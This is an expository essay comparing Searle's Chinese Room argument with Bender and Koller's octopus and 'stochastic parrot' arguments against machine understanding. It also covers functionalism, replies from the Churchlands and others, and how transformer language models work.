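# The Chinese Room and the Stochastic Parrot: Two Objections to Machine Understanding

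## Two objections and the terms they use

The Chinese Room and the stochastic parrot are objections to the claim that a computer understands language if it uses language well. The Chinese Room comes from philosophy and dates from 1980, when story-reading programs could answer a few questions about a meal in a restaurant. The stochastic parrot comes from linguistics and dates from 2020 and 2021, when neural networks trained on text from the web had begun to produce fluent paragraphs.

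John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at Berkeley, objected to what he called Strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program understands and has other mental states by virtue of running it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a person who knows no Chinese could carry out by hand a program that answers questions in Chinese and still not understand the language. He accepted that machines can think, since he took brains to be machines, but denied that anything thinks merely because of the program it runs.

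The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller focused instead on what a system learns from. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, they argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because meaning connects words to something outside language and the training data contain only words. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They chose "parrot" because the system repeats forms without reference to meaning, and "stochastic" because it combines those forms according to probabilities.

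Both objections deny that fluent output shows understanding, and Bender and Koller cite Searle's room with approval. But Searle assumes from the outset that nobody could tell the room's answers from a native speaker's, while Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sensitive enough test. Strong enough performance from such a system could therefore count against their argument but not against Searle's. Bender and Koller also allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs. Searle makes no such allowance, because his argument applies to any program, however it was developed.

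### The terms

In this debate, syntax covers the shapes of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, while semantics covers what the symbols mean. A clerk who knows no Finnish can alphabetize a list of Finnish words, because the task requires only the letters and their sequence. Sorting the words would not teach the clerk that *kuusi* means both "six" and "spruce", which is a semantic fact. When Searle calls the Chinese symbols "formal", he means that he can identify them "entirely by their shapes". Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands.

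The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. This technical term has little to do with intending. A person can think about Paris, but also about Harry Potter, who does not exist, which is one reason philosophers find intentionality puzzling. Sentences and pictures have it too, insofar as people use them to convey what is in their minds. Searle similarly argues that when people say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, they are extending their own intentionality to a tool that serves their purposes. This raises the question of whether the word "Paris" in a computer's output is about Paris because of the computer or only because of the reader.

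Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple theory, on which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play this role. On this theory, a Martian with a silicon state that plays the same role is also in pain.

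The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed an early version of functionalism in the 1960s, using a format borrowed from computing. A mind has a table of instructions of the kind "if in state *S<sub>i</sub>* and given input *I<sub>j</sub>*, go into state *S<sub>k</sub>* and produce output *O<sub>l</sub>*", and its mental states are the states in the table. For example, believing that it will rain might be a state that leads a person who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report. If this is a complete account of minds, anything that runs the right program has one. Strong AI follows directly, so an argument that refutes Strong AI also damages this kind of functionalism.

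The Turing test looks only at behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the simpler version usual today, a judge chats by text with a hidden partner, and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a human being. A functionalist need not accept a pass as proof that a machine thinks. An enormous table with a stored reply to every possible conversation could pass, but a functionalist can say that it lacks the internal states that beliefs and desires require. Searle meant his room to count against both the Turing test and functionalism, so he lets the person inside have any program a defender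 of Strong AI might write.

### Forerunners of Searle's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces Searle's argument back to Gottfried Leibniz, who early in the eighteenth century imagined a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that mechanisms cannot perceive. Searle could not accept an argument this broad, because it would apply to brains too. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see, at best, neurotransmitters being released, and Searle believed that brains do produce understanding.

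No one in the mill does the machine's work and can say what it is like. Turing introduced such a person in 1948 with what he called a paper machine, a program in ordinary English for a person to carry out. He wrote one that played chess. The operator follows the instructions and writes down strings such as "N–QB7" without needing to know the rules of chess, or even that the strings are chess moves. During the war, Turing had written similar instructions for the human "computers" who worked on German ciphers, who also didn't need to know what the procedure was for.

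In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the pseudonym A. Dneprov, applied the idea to language in his story "The Game". In the story, 1,400 mathematics students gather in a stadium. For four hours each of them takes binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, which is nearly the conclusion Searle drew nineteen years later.

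In the 1970s, philosophers in the United States devised thought experiments with similar crowds, apparently without knowing the story, while looking for problems with functionalism. Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose inner workings are telephone lines and offices full of clerks, and asked whether it could be in pain. Ned Block imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which the neurons of a brain fire. Neither case was originally about language, but both illustrate how a system can have the right organization and still seem a strange candidate for a mind. Critics of all these stories have insisted on asking how much that impression proves.

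Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and his group at Yale, whose programs read short stories and answered questions about things the stories left out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer no, though the story never says so. Schank's program gave the same answer because it had a "script", a data structure that represents what ordinarily happens in restaurants. Schank wrote that his program understood stories in the domains it had knowledge of. Searle took that literally and set out to refute it, adding that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs.

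Searle's Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking such claims since 1965 with a different argument. Dreyfus held that explicit rules could not capture human understanding, and titled his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Unlike Searle, he was predicting what computers would be unable to do, so a computer that did one of those things would refute his prediction.

### How a language model works

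A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It acquires whatever abilities it has by learning to predict text, not from scripts that people write about restaurants. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the usual design, the Transformer, which dates from 2017.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so anyone could consistently reshuffle them before training without losing anything.

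The model then replaces each label with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector for one token take in information from those of earlier tokens, and a further network transforms the result. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. They write that one can think of the initial vectors as encoding the potential meanings of tokens. Bender and Koller would object to that description. They accept that vectors capture similarities between words, but they regard such similarity as a weak reflection of meaning.

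At the top of the stack the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The man ordered a" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hamburger", "steak" and "taxi", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Bender and her co-authors used "stochastic" to refer to this draw.

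In training, the model assigns probabilities in the same way, but to text that people have already written. The training program looks up the token that came next and computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the next word was "hamburger" the penalty is about 0.41, and if it was "taxi" about 2.41. The program then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The procedure makes no explicit use of meaning or truth. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether a network can become very good at predicting the next token without picking up something of either.

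In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of instructions followed well, and then on the judgements of human raters, which makes the responses people prefer more likely. They also train models to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before answering. This matters for the parrot argument because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* on predicting strings. Read strictly, their definition excludes most of the chat systems in use in 2026, because their training also uses information about what people wanted.

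Most current systems have moved away from the definition in other respects too. Many of the strongest models turn images, audio or video into tokens and process them along with words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly extends the term "LLM" to models that handle pictures, computer code and commands to tools. It describes an agent as such a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls it produces, returns the results and repeats until the task is finished. Such a system can look up a timetable, run a program, see the error message and try something else. "Trained only on text" is no longer true of it. Searle's premise is less affected, since a photograph also reaches the model as a series of numbers.

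### What "does it understand?" can mean

People who disagree about whether a machine understands are often answering different questions, and the hamburger story can separate them.

One question is whether the system behaves competently. A competent system would say that the man did not eat the hamburger, and would still answer sensibly if the questioner changed the story so that he took the burned hamburger home for his dog. Tests can settle this question, at least for the cases tested. Searle concedes for the sake of argument that the system behaves competently.

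Whether the system's states mean anything is a separate question. Searle says the person in the room knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", and that nothing in him connects either one to hamburgers. Bender and Koller also see the problem as one of meaning, but they define understanding an expression as recovering what the speaker wanted to convey by it. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has had no access to that intent.

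Another question is whether the system represents the situation it is talking about. It does if something inside it keeps track of the hamburger left on the table and the unpaid bill, and if it uses that record to produce the answer. Researchers can look for such a record by examining the network, but finding one would not by itself show what the record is about. A street map of one town would fit a second town with the same layout equally well, so something other than the fit must make it a map of the first town.

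Another question is whether the system has experience, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system as it reads the story. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but by 2010 he was stating its conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no direct support for this shift in the original argument. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without experience. A robot might also have a dog's consciousness, beliefs and desires but understand no language.

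## Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding

Searle's paper appeared in September 1980 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints long articles with comments from other researchers. Searle's article received 27, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He had already presented the argument at several universities, and in the paper he also answers half a dozen objections he had heard there.

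Supporters of Strong AI claimed that a machine running a program such as Schank's literally understood the stories it was given, and that the program explained how people understand stories. Searle tested both claims by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. If understanding Chinese consists of running a certain program, he should come to understand Chinese by running it himself.

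### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape.

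Searle, in the room, doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", like the one in Schank's program, the second a "story", the third "questions", and the English rules the "program". Suppose the story is the one about the burned hamburger and the question is whether the man ate it. Searle matches the shapes, follows the rules and hands back symbols that mean "no". In another story the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and the rules lead Searle to symbols that mean "yes". He doesn't know that the stories are about food, or that he has given opposite answers.

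The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as a native speaker. After a while the programmers write such good rules, and Searle follows them so well, that nobody outside the room can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers are then equally convincing in both languages, but he knows what the words mean only in English. This difference can't be detected from the answers alone.

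The comparison also helps Searle answer the complaint that "understand" is vague. He agrees that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands French less well than English and German less well than French. But he needs only clear cases, and he takes English to be a clear case of a language he understands and Chinese a clear case of one he doesn't. He says that a computer doesn't understand the stories at all, whereas he partly understands German.

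van Duijn and colleagues call the choice of language tendentious, because it presents Chinese, with its 1.3 billion native speakers, as unintelligible. The argument doesn't need Chinese in particular. A Chinese speaker who knew no English could work in a room that answered questions in English, provided that the rules were in Chinese.

Searle is more cautious about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He admits he has not ruled out that his understanding of English is just more symbol manipulation of the same kind, but he finds the idea incredible and says nobody has given a reason to believe it. He does claim to have shown that such manipulation is not sufficient for understanding.

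### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this refutation as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that disproves a view by drawing a false consequence from it. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
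3. Therefore, Strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. "Any system" includes a person with a rulebook, so one person who runs the program without understanding is a counterexample. Searle's argument must apply to every possible program, or a defender could answer that he had picked the wrong one.

Premise 2 is hard to deny. If someone asked Searle in English which of the symbols meant "hamburger", he could not say. The most common reply accepts the premise, but some critics answer that he might understand Chinese without knowing it. Others, including the philosopher Mark Sprevak, question the assumption that a system such as a man in a room can run every program.

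Premise 1 is more vulnerable because it treats the system that runs the program as the thing that should come to understand. Defenders of Strong AI were not always clear about what understands. In a 1978 paper, Schank attributes understanding to the computer in the title but to the program in the text. A defender could claim that running the program produces understanding without claiming that whoever carries out the steps understands. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then be irrelevant. Proponents of the "systems reply" argue this way, attributing the understanding to the man, the rulebook and the papers together.

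In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, published in *Scientific American*, Searle (1990) wrote that there was no way he could ever learn the meanings of the symbols in the room. This claim is stronger than premise 2 requires, because the narrow argument needs only the possibility of running the program without learning them. If years of sorting Chinese text eventually taught him some Chinese, he would still have run the program on the first day without understanding a word. Bender and Koller later took up the question of whether anyone could learn meanings from text alone.

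### The broader argument

In 1984 Searle gave the Reith Lectures, an annual series on BBC radio. The second, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, was about the analogy between minds and computer programs. That year he also put forward a more general argument, which he later set out as a derivation from "axioms". In substance, the 1990 version runs:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
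3. Syntax by itself is not semantics and does not guarantee it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are not minds and do not guarantee them.

To explain the first premise, Searle uses the simple machine that Turing described in his early theory of computing. Its symbols are 0s and 1s, and its rules are instructions such as "print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1". The rules do not specify what the symbols are made of, so one could in principle build a computer from old beer cans, wires and windmills. They also do not specify what the symbols mean, so a user can let them stand for anything.

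The second premise is that thoughts are about things. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, words may go through his mind, but they are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them. One objection he lists is that this premise is false and the brain, too, contains only syntax. Anyone who accepts this objection gives up the idea that human beings have something the room lacks.

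The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, that having syntax does not guarantee having semantics. The man in the room has all the syntax and none of the semantics, and one such case would be enough to establish the premise. But the room is such a case only if nothing else in it understands Chinese, which the systems reply disputes. The broader argument is therefore no less vulnerable to that reply than the narrow one.

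Searle also calls the third premise a logical truth and defends it without relying on the man's ignorance. He imagines that the man gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own. He argues that nothing in their shapes rules out the chess reading, though he doesn't produce one that would make sense of a long Chinese conversation, and it might be very hard to find.

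The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of the magazine with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but said he was not entitled to assume his third premise, that syntax can never be enough. They thought this premise carried "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion. AI researchers were testing the hypothesis that the right structure of symbols, suitably connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have, and Searle's premise assumed that the hypothesis was false.

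The Churchlands compared Searle's argument to a mistaken objection to James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagined a critic who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that electricity and magnetism can't be sufficient for light. The critic would be wrong, because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, though their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> to be visible. The Churchlands said that Searle's room might likewise look "semantically dark" without being evidence about what symbol manipulation can do.

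Searle answered that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas symbols, considered only as symbols, have no effect except to bring about the next step of the program. A computer's hardware has other effects, such as heat and noise, but according to Strong AI the hardware doesn't matter. This is a fair objection to the parallel if a program is nothing more than symbols in Searle's sense. It does not answer the Churchlands' other point, that an impression of darkness is poor evidence. If Searle relies on logic instead, his argument depends more on its first premise, which a critic can challenge by asking whether a program running on a physical machine is still purely formal.

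### What Searle does not claim

Searle ends his 1980 paper by asking what kinds of things could think. He has no doubt that a machine can, since he counts human beings as machines. He thinks a man-made machine could too, if its makers duplicated the relevant causes, perhaps using a different chemistry. He says the same of a digital computer, because at some level of description a human being is also running programs. But he denies that anything could think *solely* because it was running the right program.

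Searle concludes only that running a program does not guarantee understanding. A computer might in principle have something else that produces understanding. To deny that an actual computer understands, Searle must also claim that it has nothing relevant besides its program. He makes this claim in 1980, saying that Schank's computer has nothing more than he has in the Chinese case. In 1990 he grants that no logical argument prevents a computer from giving off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he regards the idea as scientifically out of the question.

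Searle accepts what he calls weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. A program can model a mind as it can model the weather or an economy. He objects only when people mistake the model for an actual mind. He argues that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and that there is no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

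A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated adding machine still gives the right sums, and a defender of Strong AI can say that understanding is more like adding. Searle answers that the computer that prints "4" does not know that the symbol means 4, so even the arithmetic is meaningful only to the user. But this answer depends on his claim that symbol manipulation does not supply meaning, so the storm comparison cannot serve as separate evidence for that claim.

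He also sets no limit on what computers will be able to do. In 1990 he noted that many people think computers may come to understand Chinese but will never fall in love or have a sense of humour. He sided with the AI researchers who complained that such critics keep changing the standard. He thought a program could simulate love as well as arithmetic, but that neither simulation would be the real thing. He even granted in 1980 that if a robot behaved like a person, it would be "irresistible" to credit it with mental states, so long as nobody knew how it worked. He thought people would stop doing so once they learned that a program explained the behaviour.

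### Brains and their causal powers

Searle says that people understand because of the biology of their brains, not because their brains run a program. He compares understanding to photosynthesis and lactation, which also depend on particular physical processes, and later called his view "biological naturalism". In his example of thirst, a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and this firing causes at least some kinds of thirst. A computer could simulate this process, but Searle thinks it would not be thirsty, just as a simulated stomach could not digest a pizza.

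In 1990 Searle adds "brains cause minds" as a fourth axiom. He infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain, just as an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. He concludes from this and his broader argument that an artificial brain would have to duplicate those powers and couldn't do so just by running a program.

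Searle infers that anything else that produces a mind must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, and he calls this inference trivial. That is true if "equal" means only "enough to produce a mind", but then the conclusion doesn't help an engineer decide what to build. If "equal" means more than that, the inference fails, because brains may have more power than a mind requires. Similarly, a car with a 200-horsepower engine may reach 75 miles an hour without using all that power, so a weaker engine could reach the same speed.

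The Churchlands pressed the complaint that Searle doesn't say which of the brain's powers an artificial mind would need. A brain has the power to smell bad when it rots and to harbour certain viruses, but an artificial mind would presumably need only the powers relevant to conscious intelligence. The Churchlands thought that only research could settle which powers those are. They cited Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, whose group had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea from analog circuits. These chips responded to real light and sound without neurochemicals, and their output was very similar to that of the natural organs. The Churchlands did not claim that the retina could see, since it had no brain to send its output to.

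It can be reasonable to say that brains cause understanding before knowing how. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they could explain why. Searle admitted that scientists were largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states, and he treated whether other materials, such as silicon, could do the same as an empirical question. Yet he was certain that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", and it is hard to see how he could know this without knowing what the right kind of stuff does. He attributed mental states to dogs and monkeys because of their behaviour and the similarity of their bodies to ours. A computer that talks like a person has the behaviour but not the similar body, so his view provides no way to test whether it understands.

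This gap does not damage Searle's case against Strong AI. He does not mention brains in the narrow argument or in the first version of the broader one, so someone could accept both while thinking that he was wrong about biology. Searle also accused AI researchers of dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the body. They often attacked dualism, but he argued that they were dualists themselves because they held that the same mind could run on any hardware and so had no essential connection with the brain.

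### A language model worked out by hand

To run a language model, the man in the room needs a different rulebook, one that contains the model's parameters and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. When a slip of Chinese text arrives, he looks up each token's numerical label in a table and copies out its vector. After that, he mostly multiplies and adds.

Suppose that one small step starts with the numbers 2, −1 and 3, and that the matching parameters, called weights, are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. He multiplies each number by its weight, which gives 1, −0.2 and −0.3, and adds each result to a running total, which ends at 0.5. Each weight has cost him one multiplication and one addition. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, therefore needs about two operations per parameter. With 70 billion parameters that makes 140 billion operations per token. A year has about 31.6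 million seconds, so at one operation a second, without a break, the man needs

$$\frac{140{,}000{,}000{,}000}{31{,}600{,}000} \approx 4{,}400 \text{ years}$$

for a single token. This leaves out some smaller costs, such as the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. The model must also process the story and the question before it can answer. If they come to 50 tokens, he works for about 220,000 years before he can begin the reply. He then draws a token from the resulting probabilities and copies out the Chinese character that the table lists for it.

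He would understand the arithmetic, just as Searle understands the English rules. But he could not learn from the arithmetic that one of the labels stands for hamburgers, so premise 2 of the narrow argument seems as plausible as before. The case does require an idealization, since 4,400 years is about 55 lifetimes, and if the man hands over to a successor, no single person runs the program. Searle can avoid this by imagining a man who lives long enough, and he held that speed makes no difference, because a slow thinker is still a thinker. The Churchlands' magnet is a reason to be careful here, since the room stayed dark only because the magnet was waved too slowly. We can still trust the man when he says that *he* knows no Chinese, but we have less reason to trust an outsider's impression that nothing in this vast calculation understands it.

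The Churchlands thought that Searle's argument would not apply to neural networks even if it were sound. A network of the kind they described transforms one list of numbers into another, and they did not count this as manipulating symbols according to rules. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute anything that a parallel one can, and that people usually ran neural networks on serial machines anyway. He also imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who carry out the work of a network's nodes and connections, none of whom knows any Chinese. The Churchlands answered that no neuron understands English either, and calculated that a gym modelled on the human brain would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more people than 10,000 Earths could supply.

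Searle has the better case that learned weights do not escape the argument as he states it. Written digits are formal in his sense, since the man in the room can identify them by shape. He doesn't need to know what a number is, because he could multiply by looking up digits in tables. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) lists several ways in which language models differ from classical symbol systems, such as encoding information as values on continuous scales, processing it by multiplying matrices, and learning by association. These differences matter for theories of how a model represents language. But ordinary computer chips store the values as finite strings of digits, so a person could still do the calculation on paper.

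Recent writers have applied the Chinese Room argument to neural networks with little change. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) contrasts the room's explicit rules with a network's learned weights, but treats both as manipulating symbols without understanding them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) says that transformers follow learned statistical rules and that there is "no evidence" of comprehension. This claim is weaker than Searle's because new evidence could overturn it, whereas Searle thought he had shown by logic that running a program could never be enough for understanding.

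Learning does complicate Searle's claim that any intentionality a computer seems to have is only in the minds of its programmers and users. In Schank's case, a programmer decided which data structure would stand for paying the bill. Nobody made such decisions about the weights of a language model, which came from training on text that other people wrote, so the programmers cannot be the source of whatever the weights seem to represent. Searle could still reply that the users supply the meaning, and that training is one more program, which the man could also carry out by hand. He did say that his conclusion held "regardless of how it was programmed".

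Searle's phrases "squiggle squiggle" and "squoggle squoggle" also make the rulebook sound like a phrasebook, with a stored answer beside each question. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a finite book of that kind could not pass the test, because a questioner can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. For ten-digit numbers alone, there are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs. The book must therefore contain a general method of multiplication, and the paper concludes that the intelligence is in the rulebook. Searle could accept the method but reject the conclusion, since he says that an adding machine understands nothing even though it also has a general method. Still, anyone who agreed that nothing in the room understands Chinese while picturing a phrasebook was judging a much simpler room than the argument requires.

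## The argument that text alone gives no meaning, and the phrase "stochastic parrot"

Searle gives the man in the room a finished rulebook and asks what he gains by following it. Bender and Koller start with how a system gets its rules. A language model gets them from text, so they ask what a system could learn from text alone.

*To Dissect an Octopus*, one of several published replies to Bender and Koller's paper, recounts how the paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018. The paper won the award for best theme paper at the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. At the time, researchers and journalists were saying that models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" text, though there was already some evidence against this. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then added negated versions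 of the test items, so that words that had appeared more often with right answers now appeared equally often with wrong ones, and BERT's score fell to chance.

That result concerns one model and one test, and a later model might do better. Bender and Koller wanted an argument that would hold for every system trained only on text, however large.

### Meaning as a relation

They define meaning as a relation, which in mathematics is a set of pairs. Let *E* be the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things people want to convey or bring about by speaking. The meaning relation

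$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

contains the pair (*e*, *i*) whenever people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. One expression can belong to many pairs. "It's cold in here" can convey a fact about the room, but it can also be a request to shut the window. On this definition, to understand an expression is to recover the speaker's *i* from *e*.

Words have a standing meaning that stays the same in every context, which helps listeners do this. A further relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, pairs expressions with their standing meanings. Bender and Koller leave open what a standing meaning is, but they require it to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. "It's cold in here" is true or false of a room, whatever the speaker wants done about it. The listener identifies the standing meaning of the words, then uses the situation and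 guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera". The standing meaning of "Napoleon" does not include a hand tucked inside a coat, so the listener has to infer it.

Intents are about something outside language, but not always something physical. People also talk about bank accounts, computer files and imaginary places. Intents need not match the facts either, so someone who understands a lie recovers what the liar wants people to believe.

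Part of the dispute depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. If meaning were only a deeper kind of structure within language, a system might well learn it from text. They accept that a system could learn such structure, but they don't call it meaning because it leaves out what people use language for. A philosopher who thinks that a word's meaning is its role among other words would reject their argument at this point, before considering the octopus thought experiment.

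### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They type messages to each other on telegraphs connected by an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time he can predict with great accuracy how B will respond to A, and he notices that some words appear in similar contexts. But if he were shown a coconut among other objects, he could not tell which one the word "coconut" refers to.

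O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A's messages himself, pretending to be B. He handles small talk well because A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days, and a reply of that kind only has to fit the messages before it.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it worked and what B would improve. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build the catapult even if he had the materials. He may recall that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages about mangos and nails, and send the same reply. A might well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply that O did not put there.

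Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and frantically asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she is talking about. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the Turing test here, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception. In December 2019 they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

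The claim that O can't pick out a coconut is more convincing than the claim that he must eventually give himself away in conversation. Bender and Koller say that more text would not prevent this, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so he "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But O could rely on a general method instead of memorized replies, as Searle's rulebook must, and the story already allows him to generalize from nails to ropes. GPT-2's reply doesn't settle the matter either, since today's chat systems answer the same plea sensibly, though their training usually includes more than text.

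### Java code and jumping dogs

O would need both to know what A's words mean and to reason about weapons to give her good advice. Bender and Koller therefore add two thought experiments that test only for meaning.

In one of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The training data contains only the code, not the output that a program gives for a particular input. Someone then asks the model to execute a program. Bender and Koller say that the meaning of a Java program is a function from inputs to outputs. A program that computes *x* × *x*, for example, pairs 3 with 9. The training data includes the code for this calculation many times, without any example of 3 giving 9.

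In the other, a model trains on English text and on a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. Someone then shows the model a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and agree that it would be "patently unfair" to set them. They want the reader to ask why. A system that had learned the meaning of Java could run Java programs, and one that had learned the meaning of English could answer questions about a picture. The tests are unfair because the training data lacked what the system needed to learn.

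Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that their Java example is complicated by the unit tests in GitHub code, which check whether a program gives the right output. A unit test might check that the square of 3 equals 9. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if a human developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They count that as partial grounding.

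A learner probably does not need such equipment. Ordinary training already penalizes a language model for failing to predict the "9" at the end of that test, so the model gets some information about outputs without anyone telling it what a unit test is. English text has similar passages, such as arithmetic exercises with their answers or recipes that describe the finished dish. If all these examples count as grounding, much ordinary text is more than form; otherwise, form includes a good deal of information about what expressions do.

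Bender and Koller also reject the idea that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers pick up a word more readily when they and an adult are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about what a language model could learn, because a model processes far more language than a toddler hears.

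### The argument step by step

Without its stories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system can learn a relation only from data that carry enough information about both sides of it.
3. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. Understanding an expression means using its meaning to recover what the speaker intends.
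6. Therefore, a language model does not understand.

Premise 3 is true by definition, given how narrowly Bender and Koller use the term "language model". They say the argument does not cover a model trained further on, say, reading-comprehension questions, because the correct answers give it information about how pieces of text relate to one another.

Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2. A tiny language shows why the premise is attractive. Suppose people use one of two words, *ka* and *mo*, to report rain and the other to report sunshine. Someone who sees only the messages might learn that 70 per cent are *ka* and 30 per cent *mo*. That fits a meaning relation in which *ka* means rain as well as it fits one in which *ka* means sunshine, and the observer could not tell which is right even after seeing a million more messages.

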